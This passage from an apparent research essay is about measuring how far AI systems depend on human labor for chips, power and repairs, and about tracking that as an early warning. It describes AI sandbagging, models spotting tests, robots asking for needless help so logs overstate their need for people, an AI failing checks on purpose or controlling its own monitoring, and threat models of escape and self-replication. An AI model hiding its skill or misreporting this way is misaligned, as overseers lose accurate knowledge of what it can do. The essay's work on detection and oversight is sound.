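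An AI that planned to survive on salvaged equipment would be the hardest to notice. Without building anything, a laboratory could discover how few chips a human-level mind needs, and it could keep the result secret.

### An AI that hides its skill

AI developers already worry about models that perform worse on tests than they could. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls this sandbagging, and uses the term for both the ability and the tendency to act differently in tests than in real conditions. OpenAI plans to respond by finding tests that draw out a model's full ability, or by assuming a cautious upper limit on what it can do.

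Models can also notice that they are being tested. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026), OpenAI wrote in December 2026 that stronger models pick up signs of an artificial test and adjust to what they think the developers expect. The company now combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for bad behavior. It cautions that the agents' findings depend on their methods and access, and don't show how often the same problems occur in practice.

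Physical skill is harder to hide than a motive, because an AI that made its repair robots fail too often would lose customers to competitors. Concealment would therefore work best if the AI had no serious competitor, or if it understated its skill too slightly for anyone to bother investigating.

An AI could hide how little it needs people by asking for help it doesn't need. Suppose its robots attempt a million repairs a year and call a person to 20,000 of them, but need the person for only 2,000. Judging by the logs, people would seem essential to 2% of repairs, ten times the true figure. An owner could check by refusing help on a random sample of the jobs where the robots ask for it and failure would do no harm. If the robots then finished 270 out of 300, most of the calls were unnecessary. An AI that recognized the check could fail on purpose, so a better version would have a different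 company's software or skilled human operators control the same robots on the same jobs.

The problem is worse if the AI also runs the monitoring. One system might schedule the technicians, write the maintenance log and produce the yearly summary, so every figure would depend on it. Investigators could check those figures against tax records, door-badge data, invoices for spare parts and what they find on unannounced visits, as long as the same AI didn't handle those too.

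### What developers and governments track

Leading developers publish rules about which abilities would require stronger safeguards, mostly concerning what a model can do through a computer. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has three tiers for loss of control, which OpenAI defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model in the top tier could outperform leading experts on most complex projects, avoid detection, and "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". No tier depends on whether the model could keep a power station or a chip plant going without people. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for self-improvement.

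Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI closely tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Before adding a category, OpenAI asks whether the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Physical independence would arguably meet four of these conditions, but nobody has a standard way to measure it. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

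Other developers have chosen similar subjects. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the April 2026 update an improvement but notes that it still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability. In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and two thresholds for automated AI research, one for doing all entry-level research work and one for dramatically speeding up progress. The 2026 version also recommends thresholds for the whole industry.

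The EU code of practice requires every company that signs it to assess four risks, including loss of control. The model abilities it lists for consideration include self-replication and control of physical systems, but developers set their own risk tiers. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarizes research for governments and sets no thresholds.

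Newer proposals also center on software. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, with a first threshold that depends on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behavior. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that one suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's earlier call for international standards was mainly about self-improving AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. OpenAI began publishing reports on its models' misbehavior with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* (September 2026), starting with six cases. Those reports could reveal bad motives, but they won't show how much human labor an AI still needs.

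This gap is understandable, because a company can test its own model before release but can't test whether the world's chip suppliers could operate without their staff. Energy regulators, labor statisticians and industrial firms are much better placed to judge that, but few of them think of it as AI safety.

### What self-replication tests measure

Of the existing tests, those for self-replication sound most relevant. OpenAI's version, "autonomous replication and adaptation", covers a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and get the resources to keep growing. In a typical test, a model has to obtain a copy of its own files, rent or break into a computer, start the copy there and keep it running. It may first have to earn the money to pay for this.

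A model that passed would still depend on people for chips and electricity. Each copy would use more of both, so a successful escape would increase the AI's need for human labor. But it would reduce the AI's need for human consent, because no single owner could switch off all the copies.

These tests also deserve attention because they could warn people that an AI had escaped its makers' control while it still depended on other people's work.

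### Mapping the people AI needs

A more direct measure would be the map of the AI production stack that Cotra and Lee discussed. To be useful, it would need to record the size of each group of workers, how long AIs could cope without them, how long it would take to train other people and how long it would take to build machines for the job. The figures below are invented.

| Workers | Number | AIs could cope without them for | Time to train other people | Time to replace them with machines |
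|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-equipment engineers | 20,000 | 6 months | 5 years | 8 years |
| Power-line crews | 500,000 | 1 month | 3 months | 6 years |
| Transformer makers | 30,000 | 3 years | 1 year | 2 years |

A strike by line crews would leave the AIs in trouble for two months, until new crews finished training. A strike by engineers would leave them in trouble for four and a half years, even though there is only one engineer for every 25 line workers. A strike by transformer makers would not stop anything, because the AIs could replace them before the existing transformers gave out. If everyone died, the AIs would have supplies for only one month but would have to wait eight years for the last of the machines.

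Binder's input-output tables would be a sensible place to start, though they would need correcting. If AI uses 3% of a region's electricity, the tables would assign it 3% of the region's line crews, but the lines to its data centers might need a fifth of the crews.

Somebody would also have to decide who sees the result. A public list of the workers whose absence would hurt most would help saboteurs, and it would help a misaligned AI choose which jobs to automate. A statistics office could publish totals for each industry and keep the details confidential, as it does with company data.

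### An early warning from data centers

*You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, by someone who worked on Google's data center hardware, proposes watching for a simpler signal, a fully automated data center that keeps running without a functioning global supply chain. Until one exists, the author would treat how often people have to step in at data centers, long-distance optical networks and power plants as a proxy for the risk an AI would run by getting rid of humans.

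How often people visit a data center is a good measure. The appearance of a fully automated data center is a worse one, because a data center that needed no supply chain would have to make its own chips, and AI would already be more or less self-sufficient by the time anyone saw it.

One commenter argued that the signal might never come. An AI that only had to last a decade without maintenance could keep many disk drives switched off as spares and store extra copies of its data. Fans, disks and capacitors usually fail before the silicon chips, which are the hardest parts to replace. If each drive has a 50% chance of surviving ten years and none are replaced, a file stored on three drives has a one-in-eight chance of being lost, and a file stored on ten has about a one-in-a-thousand chance. A data center that needs weekly visits today might need none for years under an owner with different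 priorities.

Planned unattended runs would directly test whether a data center can operate without people. The operator would choose a data center with its own power supply, lock the doors, stop deliveries and record everything that would normally bring somebody in. Staff would wait nearby in case of danger, and customers' work would run elsewhere.

A short run without a breakdown is weak evidence of reliability. If breakdowns happen at random and come *M* days apart on average, the chance of getting through *T* days without one is e^(−*T*/*M*). If they average ten days apart, the chance of a 30-day run without one is 5%, so such a run is good evidence only that breakdowns average more than about ten days apart. Showing with the same confidence that they average more than a year apart would take three years without a breakdown, or a month without one at each of 36 similar sites. Testing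 many sites is quicker, but it can't reveal parts that wear out in their second year.

Such tests carry some of the danger that Heninger saw in asking an AI to recreate itself, because an engineer or an AI can then fix any failure they reveal. Measuring how long existing machines last without help seems much safer than asking an AI to make them last longer.

### When the workers really were missing

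Strikes, lockouts and epidemics have already removed workers from parts of the stack. In July 2012 the New York electricity company Con Edison locked out about 8,000 employees, and some 5,000 managers took over the essential work. Most customers kept their power for nearly four weeks, while the company postponed construction and meter reading. The lockout ended as severe storms approached. In calm weather the company could manage without its crews, mainly because people who knew the system could stand in for them.

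Samsung said that a strike by several thousand of its workers in July 2024 did not disrupt chip production, which the union disputed. Most of the staff were still at work. A plant with a month's supply of parts would also keep running through a three-week strike even if the strikers were the only people who could make more parts, so a strike that short proves little about whether the plant needs them.

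In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory list of essential workers that included power-line crews, data center staff, farm workers and, in a later version, people who make semiconductors. Estimates of how many Americans such lists covered ran to around 50 million. That figure illustrates how many jobs support one another, but it is a poor estimate of the human labor AI needs. The list also had to cover hospitals and funerals, companies lobbied to be on it, and nobody checked whether each entry was necessary by leaving those workers out.

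Companies' actions were more informative than the lists. New York's grid operator had a few dozen control-room staff live on site for weeks to keep them from catching the virus. Chip plants in Shanghai did something similar during the city's 2022 lockdown. Both cases suggest that managers thought they couldn't replace those people, at least at short notice. By contrast, TSMC's equipment engineers could diagnose some faults remotely.

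Work stoppages would be more useful evidence if somebody recorded the same things each time: how fast output fell, who filled in, what work was postponed and what broke first. If a four-week lockout in 2032 did less damage than a similar one in 2026, even with no managers filling in, that would be better evidence of declining dependence on human labor than any company's claim about automation.

### One indicator for each milestone

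Any single indicator can improve for reasons that have little to do with AI's independence from humans. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives an example from office work. GDPval, an expensive OpenAI benchmark built from realistic job tasks, looked like an excellent early sign of automation. AI models soon matched industry experts on it, yet their economic effects stayed small. Epoch AI attributes this to benchmarks favoring tidy tasks that a computer can grade. It suggests regularly testing AI on tasks that people actually do at work.

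For the AI production stack, that could mean drawing 100 repair orders at random every year from data centers, fabs and substations, and letting robots attempt them. The sample would have to come from that year's orders because, as Epoch AI points out, when AI takes over one task, people move on to whatever is still hard. With a fixed list, robots would eventually complete every order while human crews were still busy with other repairs.

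The table gives one indicator for each milestone, plus one for the whole stack and one for an AI that lives on salvage.

| Milestone | Indicator | Reading in late 2026 | Source of the reading | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General physical robots | Share of unfamiliar jobs that robots finish without help | 56% for three household chores in new homes; no figure for repairs | Figure's own trials | Companies choose the jobs; robots may be few or may wear out quickly |
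| Chips without people | Hours of human labor per wafer, including visiting engineers | About 11, without most visitors | Calculated from Samsung's targets for Taylor | Falls if suppliers take over the work |
| Power, data centers and repairs | Longest run of a data center and its own power plant with nobody entering | No example; two years for 864 servers on a staffed grid | Microsoft's Project Natick | A quiet period may end just before wear begins |
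| Armed force without soldiers | Longest time a force holds ground without human operators, supply or repair | No example; people steered the robots in a 2024 attack near Kharkiv | The Ukrainian brigade's report | Armies hide results; command can pass to AI without any change in this figure |
| The whole stack | Number of people AIs could not replace in time | Tens of millions | A guess by Cotra and Lee | A few specialists can matter more than millions of others |
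| Living on salvage | Number of chips that run one human-level mind | Unknown; estimates run from one to several thousand | Byrnes and his critics | A secret improvement in software could change it overnight |

Most of these measurements are old, missing or based on a similar ability. Only the robot figure comes from a direct test of the ability in question, and that test was limited to housework.

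### Noticing and acting

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three tasks for people and institutions: assessing what AI systems can do, recognizing a dangerous process, and acting "while effective intervention remains possible". People could do the first two well and still fail at the third.

The longer governments take to act, the earlier they need a warning, so the warning threshold has to be higher than the level they fear. Suppose the number of people AIs need is halving every year, and governments want new rules working before it falls below 100,000. If it takes a year to collect the figures, a year to agree on a response and two years to carry it out, the number will halve four times in the meantime, so the threshold has to be 1.6 million. If the number halves every two years, a threshold of 400,000 is early enough.

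Acting on the milestones would also be expensive. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety work, and Anews reports that the company cited the competitive cost of the pause as a reason for common standards. That pause involved one company and its own software, but slowing the automation of chip plants, mines and power grids would take agreement among many firms and governments, each of which would lose money by going first. During Cotra's ambiguous period, each could also plausibly argue that people were still essential.

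Some responses also stop being available. A government could require that trained people remain able to run the grid by hand, which would be cheap while they still had jobs. Electricians train for four to five years and learn mostly from other electricians, so a country that let its crews retire and decided in 2035 to replace them would not have new ones until about 2040, if anyone was left to teach them.
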